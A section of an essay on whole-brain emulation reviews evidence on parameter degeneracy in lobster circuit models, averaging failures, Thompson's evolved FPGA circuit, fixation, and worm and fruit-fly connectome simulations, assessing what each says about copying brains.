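In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced the circuit to three model cells connected by seven inhibitory synapses. One cell is a pacemaker that fires bursts on its own. The other two, LP and PY, stop firing while the pacemaker inhibits them and fire once the inhibition ends, LP before PY. The researchers gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance), at which a synapse almost completely determines the receiving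 cell's voltage. They also made five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in how many ions of each kind their membranes let through. They simulated all 20,250,000 (5⁶ × 6⁴) possible circuits, which took several months.

About 4 million of the circuits, or 20 per cent, produced a rhythm with the bursts in the right order. A stricter test, based on recordings from 99 lobsters, required a circuit to fall within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent. They included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses appeared at every strength tested. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak, exceeding 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the successful circuits. Prinz and colleagues then chose one successful circuit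 and found 633 within 10 per cent of it on every feature. Most of the synapse strengths in these circuits still varied across the whole range.

This result helps the case for emulation because it means some errors are harmless. If very different values of p give the same rhythm, a copy can have the wrong value for a synapse and still do what the original did. Later modelling in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* supports this, with a collection of similar pyloric circuits in which 7 of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94 per cent of their allowed range.

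But the same simulations show that a value that works in one circuit can cause another to fail. About 44 in 45 of the 20 million circuits fail, even though nearly every individual value also occurs in circuits that work. In some of the failures, a cell never bursts, bursts irregularly or fires in the wrong order. In one comparison, five circuits with identical synapse strengths produced five different rhythms because their cells differed, and only one rhythm resembled the lobster's. Someone who measured every synapse perfectly but guessed at the cells could have ended up with any of the five.

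Errors in estimating the properties of cells may do more harm than errors in estimating the strength of synapses. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested 100 versions of the circuit that had different parameters but similar output. They withstood changes to their synapses better than changes to their intrinsic conductances, which are those of the cell's own membrane. This is awkward for emulation because the size of a synapse gives at least a hint of its strength, whereas an ordinary electron microscope image reveals very little about the channels that let ions through a membrane.

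All of these results come from models. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of simulated circuits is a suitable way to find out if real nervous systems vary so widely. The doubt is reasonable, since a simulation shows which combinations would work, not which ones lobsters have. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) studied the question in the laboratory and found, as their title *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions* indicates, that synapses can make up for differences between cells. The builders of an emulation still have a special reason to care about the simulations, because an emulation is itself a model and they need to know which errors a model can contain and still work.

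A more serious limit is that the circuits were shown to produce the same rhythm only under the conditions of the test. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that disturbing two apparently identical circuits can reveal differences between them. Prinz and colleagues expected that fewer of their circuits would pass if each also had to work properly under neuromodulators, which real lobsters use to switch between patterns. A copied brain might therefore behave well when first switched on but fail later, under stress or in a fever. A generic mind could use any parameters that work in all the conditions a brain normally meets, but preserving an individual requires parameters that make the copy respond to each disturbance roughly as that person's brain would have.

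### An average neuron unlike any of the originals

Builders who can't measure a parameter in the brain they are copying might use the average from other brains. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, show how this can fail. They measured three potassium conductances of the same identifiable neuron in 22 crab preparations, and found that the largest values were about three to four times the smallest. To see what averaging does to data this variable, they used simulated neurons, whose properties they knew completely.

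Researchers built 2,000 model neurons, each with five conductances chosen at random. Of these, 164 fired in bursts of exactly one spike, and the researchers treated them as if they were recordings of the same neuron in 164 animals. They then built a neuron from the average conductances, as modellers usually do. It fired three spikes per burst, although every neuron used in the average fired only one.

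The reason is that, to fire a second spike within a burst, the cell needs both enough sodium conductance to start the spike and enough potassium conductance to reset the membrane after the previous one. A neuron with a low value of either fires only once. One of the single-spike neurons had a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20, in millisiemens per square centimetre, while another had 50 for sodium and 100 for potassium. The neuron halfway between them has 225 for sodium and 60 for potassium, and neither value is low. On a plot of sodium against potassium conductance, the single-spike neurons form an L, and the average of points along both arms lies outside it.

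Golowasch and colleagues built another 500 neurons with conductances within one standard deviation of the average, but only 28 per cent fired single spikes. Averaging did work for neurons that fire two or more spikes per burst, but one can't tell in advance from the averages and standard deviations whether it will work.

Golowasch and colleagues recommend measuring several properties together in the same cell. This recommendation is compatible with the proposal to model each type of neuron once and reuse the model, as long as the template is a real cell and not a blend of several. It is harder to reconcile with assembling a brain from scattered measurements, where the sodium value might come from one animal and the potassium value from another. Even a good template from one animal may fit another animal's circuit poorly, because the lobster simulations show that cells must also suit their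 synapses.

### A circuit that used more than its wiring

The equations in the lobster and crab models include everything that affects the models' behaviour. Someone copying a real system can't be sure that their description of it is as complete. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes an electronic circuit that depended on something missing from its complete official description.

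Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip of small logic cells that a computer can rewire by loading new settings. He worked with a corner of 100 cells, where 1,800 bits set what each cell did and which neighbours it took signals from. The circuit had to output one steady voltage when its input alternated 1,000 times a second and a different one when it alternated 10,000 times a second. It had no clock to time the input, and each cell passed on a signal in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the waves the circuit had to tell apart.

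Thompson used a program to evolve the circuit instead of designing it himself. The program started with 50 random settings and tried each on the actual chip. For each new generation, it kept the best setting, bred the other 49 mainly from the more successful ones, and made a few random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit performed the task with no visible fault.

Thompson then searched for cells that he could hold at a constant value without harming the circuit's performance, which left 32 that mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. In one case the damage was severe, although none of the cell's neighbours used its result. He suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. In a simulation of only the chip's logic, they would have had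 no effect on the output.

When Thompson loaded an exact copy of the best circuit's settings into a different part of the same chip, where the silicon was slightly different, its score fell by about 7 per cent. The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved, but made errors when he warmed it with a light bulb or opened the windows on a cool evening.

This is a real but fairly mild warning about copying. The score measures the gap between the circuit's average output for the two inputs, so the relocated circuit still distinguished them most of the time. Another circuit from the same population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect performance in the new location, and 100 further generations restored perfect performance.

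Neurons also influence each other outside their wiring. They can affect their neighbours through electric fields, and neuromodulators reach cells with which the sender has no synapse. But brains may depend less on the peculiarities of individual hardware than Thompson's circuit did. He evolved it on one patch of one chip, so nothing penalized a circuit for exploiting that patch's quirks. He proposed testing future candidates on about ten chips at different temperatures, hoping that only circuits that tolerated the differences would succeed. Animals have always faced a similar test, because each one grows a slightly different brain and has to survive with it while its temperature and chemistry fluctuate.

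### Whether some details can be left out

If natural selection has made brains tolerant in this way, there may be a level of detail below which a copier can ignore what is going on. This is the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom assume. In terms of the equation at the start, it means that one can replace the full state x with a much shorter list z, such as the voltage and a few chemical concentrations in each small stretch of a neuron, and that z follows a law of its own:

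dz/dt ≈ F(z; W, p, u)

The molecules that z omits can make it fluctuate randomly, but they must not change where it tends to go. If they do, the law for z doesn't hold, and the copier has to add more variables.

The physicist Richard Jones doubts that z can be much shorter than a list of molecules. In the passages quoted in *Reply to Jones on Ems*, he says that nobody designed the brain, and that its activity constantly rebuilds its connections through molecules that change shape in response to their surroundings. He concludes that the molecule is the basic unit of information processing in biology, and that the process is also random.

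Hanson replies that evolution is a kind of designer, and that its products show familiar design principles. Cells specialize, and each contributes to the body through only a few of its many physical properties. He points out that FPGAs already let signal processing alter the hardware, and that randomness is easy to imitate. He also says that most people who think emulation is possible expect the scan to record a good deal of chemistry as well as shape.

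Hanson's answer on randomness is enough, because an emulation doesn't have to match the original exactly. Jones's conclusion about molecules goes further than his evidence. A synapse may depend on thousands of receptor molecules but behave according to how many there are, in which case the copier needs only their number and not their positions. Jones's point about molecules is a reason to include more chemistry in z, which Hanson is willing to do.

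Hanson's argument is weaker when he claims that signal processors keep their signals separate from the rest of their physics. Thompson's circuit processed signals and was produced by a form of evolution, yet it worked by mixing its signals with the rest of its physics. It even ran on an FPGA, the device Hanson offers as a reassuring example. The principle probably holds for systems that have had to work reliably in varied conditions, which would include brains, but then it is a tendency with possible exceptions. It also doesn't identify which few quantities carry the signals. Hanson treats finding them and working out how each part turns its inputs into outputs as a modest task, but it is most of the copier's work.

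*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* reports a related objection from the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta. Chalmers had argued that replacing someone's neurons one by one with computer chips would leave that person's conscious experience unchanged. Chirimuuta (2024) answers that the perfect input-output equivalent of a neuron "would have to be something more like a duplicate", which would take far more than electronics. The shortcut claim is only about abilities, so it doesn't need Chalmers's conclusion. But Chirimuuta's point matters for premise 2, because if only a duplicate of a neuron responds to every input as the neuron does, any shorter description will sometimes give the wrong response.

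How much a wrong response matters depends on how often it occurs and whether the errors accumulate. The cells in the successful lobster circuits were far from perfect equivalents of one another, yet the rhythm stayed within the range of real animals. In 1991, Mahowald and Douglas built an electronic neuron that fired in the same pattern as a neuron from the cortex when both received a steady current. That is a much easier test than matching a neuron with thousands of inputs in a working brain, but it shows that a useful equivalent doesn't always have to be a duplicate.

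*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* defines a simulation as a system whose measurable properties map onto the mathematical states of a model of the original. A duplicate must also have the same kinds of properties and causal processes as the original, but only those relevant to the phenomenon in question. An artificial heart can therefore count as a duplicate even though it lacks most of a heart's biology. On this view, scientists have to find out for each ability which details are relevant. A level of detail that is enough for a stomach rhythm may be too coarse for forming a memory, so evidence of scale separation in one circuit gives only limited support to the assumption that the whole brain has it.

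### What fixation destroys

Even if scientists knew which details to record, those details would have to survive until the scan. Before slicing a brain, scientists have to stop it from decaying, usually with chemicals called aldehydes that bind its proteins together. Some biologists who prepare brains for the electron microscope object that this step, called fixation, destroys part of what an emulation needs.

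Fixatives are slow compared with the brain. Even a strong one flowing through a small specimen takes hundreds of milliseconds to act, and cells begin to degenerate in that time. Freezing is much quicker, but only near the surface. A specimen slammed against a metal block at the temperature of liquid helium freezes there in about a tenth of a millisecond. The tissue is in excellent condition to a depth of about 5 micrometres, but at around 20 micrometres ice crystals tear it apart. A human brain is more than ten centimetres across. The critics conclude that a scan of a human brain would record a dying organ, in which ions have leaked from their compartments and the fixative has altered many of the proteins.

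This claim is too pessimistic about wiring. The 2024 map of the fruit fly's brain came from fixed tissue, and researchers could follow fine fibres all the way through. The map shows that fixation need not destroy W, but because a fly's brain is tiny, it doesn't prove that fixation works equally well throughout a human brain.

Losing the voltages and ion concentrations, which belong to x, may not matter much. Prinz and colleagues started each of their 20 million circuits from an arbitrary state and ran it for three seconds before measuring anything, so that the effects of that state could die away. The surgical patients who recover from electrical silence suggest that whole brains can restart in a similar way. But some cells' behaviour depends on what has happened to them before. In the lobster study, one version of the PY cell stayed silent until another cell inhibited it, and then fired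 indefinitely. In a brain, cells of this kind could hold a thought or the position of the eyes. An emulation that lost such a state would forget what the person was doing at the moment of death, which is a small loss if it could still form the next thought.

The objection is strongest for the slower chemistry that belongs to p, such as the number of receptors at a synapse or the chemical tags that make a protein more or less active. If fixation changes these in a regular way, researchers who know about the change can study it in other brains and correct for it. If dying synapses swell, for example, and the software doesn't correct for this when it infers strength from size, it will overestimate the strength of every synapse, the kind of error that made the one-unit memory run away. But if fixation makes two synapses of different strengths look identical, no correction will help, because the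 scan doesn't contain the difference.

Researchers could find out how often this happens by measuring the strength of many synapses in living tissue, fixing the same tissue, and trying to recover those strengths from the images and any chemical labels. If the recovered strengths were close enough to the measured ones, the critics would be wrong about synapses, at least in tissue of that kind. If they weren't, sharper images would not help, and a copied brain would have to get the missing strengths from another source.

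## Models built from worm and fly wiring

Biologists have mapped the complete wiring of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the fruit fly, and several groups have turned the maps into running models. The maps do not include the strength of the synapses, so each group had to get those values elsewhere, and the groups used very different sources.

Premise 4 of the shortcut claim is that a computer applying the right rules to a brain's scanned condition has that brain's abilities. No worm or fly model fully tests this, because nobody has scanned everything that matters in even a worm's nervous system or knows all the rules it follows. A model may fail because data are missing, so its failure doesn't count against premise 4. Its success supports the premise only if it came from the copied wiring rather than something the builders added. Anyone judging a model therefore has to separate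 what its builders copied from the animal, what they assumed, what they fitted or trained, and what they checked against living animals.

### A worm with 302 neurons

*C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and, in its usual hermaphrodite form, has 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring in 1986. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* reports that biologists can identify the same neurons in every worm and that the connections are largely the same. The 1986 map had a major gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, which runs along the worm's underside. Some earlier attempts to complete the map relied on the unjustified assumption that a few reconstructed neurons were typical of the others.

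Modellers have had the worm's wiring for forty years. *OpenWorm* describes an open project that connected a simulated worm body, which moves through fluid or gel, to software for modelling networks of neurons. Its developers hoped that biologists would use it for experiments, because a programmer can disable any part of a simulated worm.

The most direct evidence of how well wiring explains the worm's activity comes from living animals. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate individual neurons while they imaged calcium across the worm's head. Calcium rises when a neuron is active. For 23,433 pairs of neurons, they measured whether activating one excited or inhibited the other, how strongly and how quickly. The results differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy. Experiments with mutant worms showed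 that part of the difference comes from extrasynaptic signalling, in which neurons release chemicals that affect cells they have no synapse with.

Better estimates of synapse strength would not fix this, because the map omits any connection made by a chemical that drifts between neurons. A modeller who adjusts only the mapped synapses might still match the recordings, but the model would produce the right activity through the wrong mechanism. It could fail if something changed the chemical signal but not the synapses.

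Modellers can also test their models against the atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* repeats the experiment in software on a core group of neurons involved in forward and backward movement, stimulating one at a time and comparing the responses with those that Randi and colleagues measured. Without any stimulus, the model's forward neurons settle at a higher level than its reversal neurons, which amounts to a bias towards crawling forward. Other researchers had found the same bias in the worm's network.

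BAAIWorm is a more ambitious model that includes a body. National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* dates its publication to December 2024. The team modelled 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, those that earlier studies had linked to sensation and movement. Besides the wiring, their data included the shapes of the neurons, models of their ion channels and electrical recordings from single cells. A passage from their paper, reprinted in Lifeboat Foundation's *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2025), describes the model at this stage as "only structurally accurate", because the network as a whole did not yet behave realistically. The team then optimised it using recordings of population activity. When they connected it to a simulated body in a three-dimensional environment,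 it zigzagged towards an attractive source, as real worms do.

Before optimisation, the team had the wiring, realistic cell shapes and ion channels, but still did not have the worm's dynamics. This bears directly on the objection to the shortcut claim. The team then used recorded activity to build the model, so its resemblance to that activity is weak evidence that it is right. The zigzag is a better test, but a coarse one, because many different controllers could steer a worm along such a path.

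### One equation for every neuron in a fly's brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, took almost the opposite approach to BAAIWorm. They modelled 127,400 neurons, nearly all of those in the 2024 map of the fruit fly's brain, as simply as they could, and trained nothing. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, with a second equation for the input it receives:

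dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

The resting voltage V_rest is −52 millivolts (mV), and g is the drive from other neurons. This drive fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds (ms), and the voltage v drifts back to rest with a time constant T of 20 ms. When v reaches −45 mV, the neuron spikes, and the program returns v to −52 mV and holds it there for 2.2 ms. The spike takes 1.8 ms to affect the neurons it connects to. If the spiking neuron has n synapses onto one of them, that neuron's g rises by 0.275 × n mV, or falls by the same amount if the spiking neuron is inhibitory.

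These values determine how many synapses a connection needs to make the downstream neuron fire. v peaks about 9 ms after a single spike, at 0.157 times the jump in g, so each synapse contributes about 0.043 mV. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so one spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through at least 162 synapses. If the upstream neuron spikes 100 times a second, roughly 50 synapses are enough, because each spike adds to what remains of the effect of earlier ones.

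All 127,400 neurons in the model have the same threshold, time constants and delays, although real fly neurons differ in all of these. Most of these values come from earlier models or from recordings of fly neurons. Shiu and colleagues decided whether each neuron excites or inhibits others using software that predicts its neurotransmitter from microscope images. They treated neurons that release neuromodulators such as dopamine as ordinary excitatory cells, and left out neuropeptides (small proteins that neurons use as signals) and gap junctions (direct electrical contacts between cells). They also assumed that no neuron fires without input. An inhibitory neuron in the model therefore has no effect on a silent neuron, whereas in a living brain it could quiet one that fires spontaneously.

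They fitted only one number, the 0.275 mV that each synapse contributes. They set it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fires at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Changing this number can make the whole brain more or less excitable, but it can't specify which of thousands of neurons should respond to sugar and which to water.

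The wiring evidently supplies that information. Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths at random and stimulated the sugar neurons again. MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 shuffled versions, but in every run with the real wiring. In the model, sugar on one side also activated the MN9 on the opposite side more strongly, which fits the way a real fly curves its proboscis towards the food.

Some of the model's predictions were new. Biologists had thought that taste neurons labelled by the receptor Ir94e attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, but not enough to cancel a strong sugar signal, whereas bitter-sensing neurons could cancel it completely. Shiu and colleagues found the same pattern when they activated the neurons with light in living flies. Activating either group made flies extend the proboscis less often to weak sugar water,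 but only the bitter neurons stopped them from responding to a strong solution.

Another prediction concerned grooming, which flies perform when something disturbs their antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a grooming neuron called aBN1, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the simulation, only the 103-synapse group strongly activated aBN1, a difference that synapse counts alone would not have revealed. Imaging in living flies confirmed the difference. Shiu and colleagues traced it to three apparently inhibitory neurons that receive input from the 78-synapse group and connect to aBN1. Silencing these neurons in the model let the 78-synapse group activate aBN1 too, though nobody had yet tried this in a fly.

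### What the model's 91 per cent accuracy counts

Shiu and colleagues report that 91 per cent of 164 predictions agreed with experiments. Most were yes-or-no predictions about particular neurons, such as whether a neuron responds to water or whether silencing it makes a fly less likely to extend its proboscis. The figure does not measure how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces or how closely its firing rates match real ones. Shiu and colleagues say the absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

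Most of the predictions came from a single experiment. The researchers activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether flies lifted the proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause this and 95 would not. Ten of the 11 did, and so did 4 of the 95, so the model was right about 101 types, or 95 per cent. But answering "no" every time would have been right for 92 types, or 87 per cent. The model identified 10 of the 14 types that do lift the proboscis, with only one false alarm, which is more informative than its overall accuracy. Those results are for simulated neurons firing 50 times a second, and raising the rate to 200 adds five false alarms.

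Without this experiment the accuracy falls to 84 per cent, or about 49 of the remaining 58 predictions. That is still a good result for a model with one fitted number. In the announcement of its simulated fly, as reprinted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, Eon Systems said that the model predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy. That figure matches the 101 correct predictions out of 106, but those predictions concern only a single movement of the proboscis.

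The model's errors fit its known omissions. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it does not have this effect in the simulation. Phantom appears to inhibit another inhibitory neuron, but no neuron in the model fires spontaneously, so there is no inhibition for Phantom to remove. The model also did not predict the importance of a cell type called Usnea. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea uses neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. When they reduced a protein that cells need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

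The model tolerates large errors in synapse strength. Making every synapse 30 per cent weaker reduced its accuracy from 91 to 85 per cent, and making every synapse 30 per cent stronger reduced it to 88 per cent. An error of only 10 per cent ruined the one-unit memory, but here Shiu and colleagues adjusted the sensory input to compensate for the change, and most of the tests check only whether a neuron fires. A circuit that has to hold an exact level of activity would probably tolerate much less error.

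Errors about whether synapses excite or inhibit made the model's predictions worse still. In flies, the neurotransmitter glutamate can excite or inhibit, but Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always inhibits. When they made it excitatory, the bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer inhibited feeding, and the share of false alarms in the proboscis experiment rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

These results support premise 4, but only narrowly. Accurate wiring and very crude rules are enough to predict much of how signals pass from taste neurons to the muscles of the proboscis. Shiu and colleagues doubt that the model gets precise dynamics right, and it doesn't include hunger, memory or learning.

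### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, whose team includes Shiu, showed a video of a simulated fly that follows taste cues to slices of banana, stops to clean itself when virtual dust builds up, and then eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the simulation works and describes it as combining components that other researchers had already published. The Decoder noted at the time that Eon had released the code for the brain model, which came from the 2024 paper, but not the code that connected it to the body.

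When the simulated fly touches food, Eon's software activates taste neurons in the brain model, and spikes pass through the model's copied connections until some reach MN9. Similarly, dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, whose signals reach the neurons that command grooming. Both pathways had already worked in the brain model before it was connected to a body.

The fly also has a separate vision model, a trained network whose output Eon feeds into the matching neurons of the brain model. Eon describes these signals as "somewhat decorative" because they have little influence on what the fly does. Looming objects activate escape neurons in the brain model, but in March the simulated body had no escape behaviour for them to trigger.

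Eon's team chose the output neurons by hand. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body, and they act in groups. Eon uses a handful that earlier experiments had linked to particular actions. Two, DNa01 and DNa02, control turning, and another, oDN1, controls forward speed. The team also decided how much a given amount of firing should change the simulated fly's speed or direction. Eon says such details were "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand" and that measurements of how these neurons drive behaviour would help.

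The body is NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints that runs in a physics simulator. Separate controllers, which had learned to walk by imitating real flies, turn commands such as "faster" or "left" into movements of individual joints. The brain and body exchange information every 15 ms, which Eon thinks may be too slow for some behaviours.

Eon compares this arrangement to predicting a car's movement from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without modelling the engine. The comparison is fair, but it implies that little of the visible behaviour tests the wiring. A short program that groomed when dust built up, turned towards food and ate on contact could operate the same controllers and might produce much the same video. A better test would be to shuffle the connections, as Shiu and colleagues did, and see which behaviours remained. Eon does not report such a test. It does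 warn that the results do not prove structure alone can recover everything a fly does, and it expects that more learning and more functional data will be necessary.

Realistic walking is especially poor evidence that a model has copied a brain. Researchers have connected the wiring of the legless worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly's body and trained the combination by trial and error to copy the leg movements of real flies. It walked realistically, and the worm's simulated neurons even fired in regular cycles because sensors in the moving legs sent them a cyclic signal. Someone who saw only the walk and the neural activity might have concluded that the wiring suited the body.

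### Flies that play video games

In September 2026 researchers published a map of the central nervous system of a male fruit fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, which announces the work with the HHMI Janelia research centre, calls the map the largest brain map so far. It includes the ventral nerve cord, which the 2024 map lacked. Like a spinal cord, the ventral nerve cord carries motor signals to the body and sensory signals back. With the cord mapped, modellers could in principle follow a command from the brain to the muscles instead of deciding by hand what each descending neuron does.

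Within days, people were posting videos in which the new wiring seemed to play the shooting game Doom, build things in Minecraft or control a robot. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose source code he could find and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation through the wiring to movement. The title refers to a demonstration based on Beat Saber, a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music. Its creator said that the system was overtrained on one piece of music and didn't work on others, and it made little use of its visual input.

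Many of the other projects trained a very flexible layer on top of the wiring, or used training to change the strengths of the connections themselves. In those cases, Mineault writes, "the connectome is beside the point". A layer of this kind takes the activity x of the simulated neurons and calculates an action:

action = D(x; θ)

Training adjusts the numbers θ in the function D until the actions earn a good score. If D has enough of these numbers, and x contains some information about what is on the screen, training can usually find a D that works. A network of randomly connected neurons might supply x just as well. To show that a fly's wiring helps, the programmer would have to train the same layer on a shuffled version of that wiring and compare the scores.

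Mineault still welcomes the demonstrations as a way for the public to engage with the science, and thinks they may lead to some real research. In his view, running a full sensorimotor loop through an intact connectome is an unsolved research problem.

### Copying the wiring and learning the rest

Training can estimate parameters that a scan leaves out, provided the wiring limits what the training can do. The best example comes from the part of the fly's brain that detects motion.

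To tell whether a bright edge is moving up or down, a neuron must compare the light at one point now with the light at a neighbouring point a moment earlier. Some of its inputs must therefore act more slowly than others. The wiring map shows where the inputs come from but not which of them are slow.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues assembled the wiring of 64 cell types from several partial maps. The fly's eye consists of hundreds of nearly identical units, so they assumed the circuit behind each one was the same and repeated it across 721 columns. The resulting model has 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections. Cells of the same type share a time constant and a resting voltage, and synapses share a strength if they connect the same source type to the same target type. This leaves 734 unknown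 parameters, or about one for every 2,000 connections.

To find them, the researchers trained the model to estimate the direction and speed of motion in clips from an animated film, using no recordings from flies. A second network translated the model's activity into an answer. Like the flexible layers in the game demonstrations, this network could have computed the motion on its own, but Lappalainen and colleagues gave it only the model's activity at a single instant. Since motion involves a change over time, the simulated neurons had to compare past and present.

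Training from 50 different starting points produced 50 models. Lappalainen and colleagues compared the ten that performed the task best with results from 26 experimental studies. Experiments had established whether each of 32 types of neuron in the fly's visual system responds more strongly to increasing or decreasing light. The ensemble predicted all 32 preferences correctly, and the best single model predicted 30. The ensemble also correctly identified T4 and T5 neurons as motion detectors, and predicted that their main inputs are not. It made some mistakes, such as predicting the wrong response to brief flashes for the cell type Tm4.

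The researchers then removed one ingredient at a time and found that both the wiring and the training were necessary. With the full wiring but random parameters, the model still predicted which cells prefer light or dark, but it did poorly on the direction of motion. Training did not help much when the model included only which cell types connect and not which individual cells.

Another of these tests bears on the model by Shiu and colleagues, in which every neuron has the same parameters. Lappalainen and colleagues merged all the excitatory types into one, all the inhibitory types into another and the few mixed types into a third, and the trained model then did no better than one with random parameters. Identical neurons may be enough for predicting whether a sugar signal reaches a motor neuron, but apparently not for modeling a circuit that relies on differences in timing.

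### Several answers from the same wiring

Even with the same wiring and the same task, the 50 models did not all work in the same way. In real flies, a subtype of motion detector called T4c responds to upward motion. In the models, T4c preferred upward motion in some, downward motion in others, and had no preference in a third group. The models with the correct preference had the lowest average error, at 5.297, compared with 5.316 for those with the opposite preference and 5.357 for those with none. Task performance therefore favoured the correct preference, but the average error was only 0.4 per cent higher in models with the opposite one.

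The upward and downward models differed because of two neurons that inhibit T4c, called Mi4 and Mi9. In a real fly, Mi4 responds to light and Mi9 to dark. In the models that got T4c's direction wrong, these preferences were reversed. An experimenter who measured only T4c could discard those models and infer the preferences of Mi4 and Mi9 without recording from them.

In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a general theory of which solutions remain possible when a network's wiring is known but the properties of its individual neurons are not. Their fuller account, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, uses two artificial networks. A "teacher" represents the real brain, and a "student" has the same connections but different neuron and synapse parameters. Training adjusts the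 student to reproduce the teacher's activity. Because the researchers built the teacher, they can check whether training has found the right solution. They conclude that wiring alone often does not determine the dynamics of a network that performs a given task.

Two neurons in a chain are enough to see why. Suppose an input u drives neuron A, which drives neuron B:

τ_A · da/dt = −a + u

τ_B · db/dt = −b + a

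In one brain, A has a time constant of 10 ms and B has one of 40 ms. In another, the values are swapped. If both neurons start at rest, B's activity is exactly the same in the two brains for any input, because the order of the two delays doesn't affect it. When a steady input switches on, for example, B reaches 24 per cent of its final level after 20 ms in both. A modeller could therefore never tell the brains apart by training on B's output alone. But in those 20 ms A reaches 86 per cent of its final level in one brain and only 39 per cent in the other, so a single recording from A would be enough to determine both time constants.

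Real circuits have many more neurons and unknowns, but recordings from a small subset of neurons can still remove the ambiguity, according to the abstract of Beiran's talk on the seminar site World Wide. This is encouraging for emulation because recording every neuron in a large brain seems out of reach. It also strengthens the case that Zanichelli and colleagues make for recording living brains as well as mapping dead ones.

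Lappalainen and colleagues tested when wiring is most informative by building artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They treated each network as a brain, copied its wiring and trained the copy on the same task. When neurons had only 10 per cent of the possible connections, activity in the copies had a typical correlation of 0.85 with activity in the originals, where 1 would be a perfect match. At 80 per cent, the correlation fell to 0.38 because more connection strengths were unknown. When the copies also received rough estimates of those strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 however dense the connections were. Brains are sparsely connected, which makes them easier to copy this way, and the last result suggests that even imperfect measurements of synapses would help.

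Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, used the same fly vision model to test whether real wiring helps a network learn faster. When a network with the real wiring and a randomly connected one started from the same random parameters, there was almost no difference in error. The difference was also negligible with a stricter control, which swapped connections but kept the number of inputs and outputs of every neuron. In Dhiman's first comparison, the network with the real wiring had an error of 0.514 after five training steps, against 0.698 for the random one, but both had started with parameters from a model already trained on the real wiring, which gave the real wiring an unfair advantage.

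This result is a useful warning about comparisons, but weak evidence that the wiring doesn't matter. Dhiman trained the networks for only five or ten steps, and the stricter control made 250,000 swaps among about 1.5 million connections. Each swap changes two connections, so at least two-thirds of the original wiring stayed in place. The experiment also measured how quickly the networks learned, whereas Lappalainen and colleagues asked whether the simulated neurons respond like the fly's own. The wiring could be essential for reproducing those responses even if it doesn't speed up learning.

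### Wiring that is inherited and wiring that is learned

Shiu and colleagues used a map of one fly's brain and tested its predictions on other flies. This works because the wiring is nearly the same in every fly. Mineault points out that wiring drives much of what a fly's brain does, while much of the activity in mammalian cortex, the outer layer of the brain that humans use for language and planning, depends on learning. A map of one French speaker's cortex would poorly predict which neurons respond to a French word in another speaker, and could not predict this at all for someone who had never learned French.

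Learned wiring also makes it harder to share parameters. Lappalainen and colleagues reduced more than a million unknowns to 734 by assuming that synapses between the same two cell types have the same strength. In a cortex, this assumption could erase what the animal has learned, as could modelling each type of neuron only once. Giving each synapse its own value would avoid that, but would leave far more numbers to measure or infer.

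Choosing a training task is another difficulty. Biologists had studied motion detection in flies for decades, so Lappalainen and colleagues knew what to train their model to do. Nobody can specify a comparable task for most areas of human cortex. Training a copied cortex on some general test of ability might produce a capable system, but the test would not provide information about a particular person's memories, so nothing in the training would lead the model to reproduce them.

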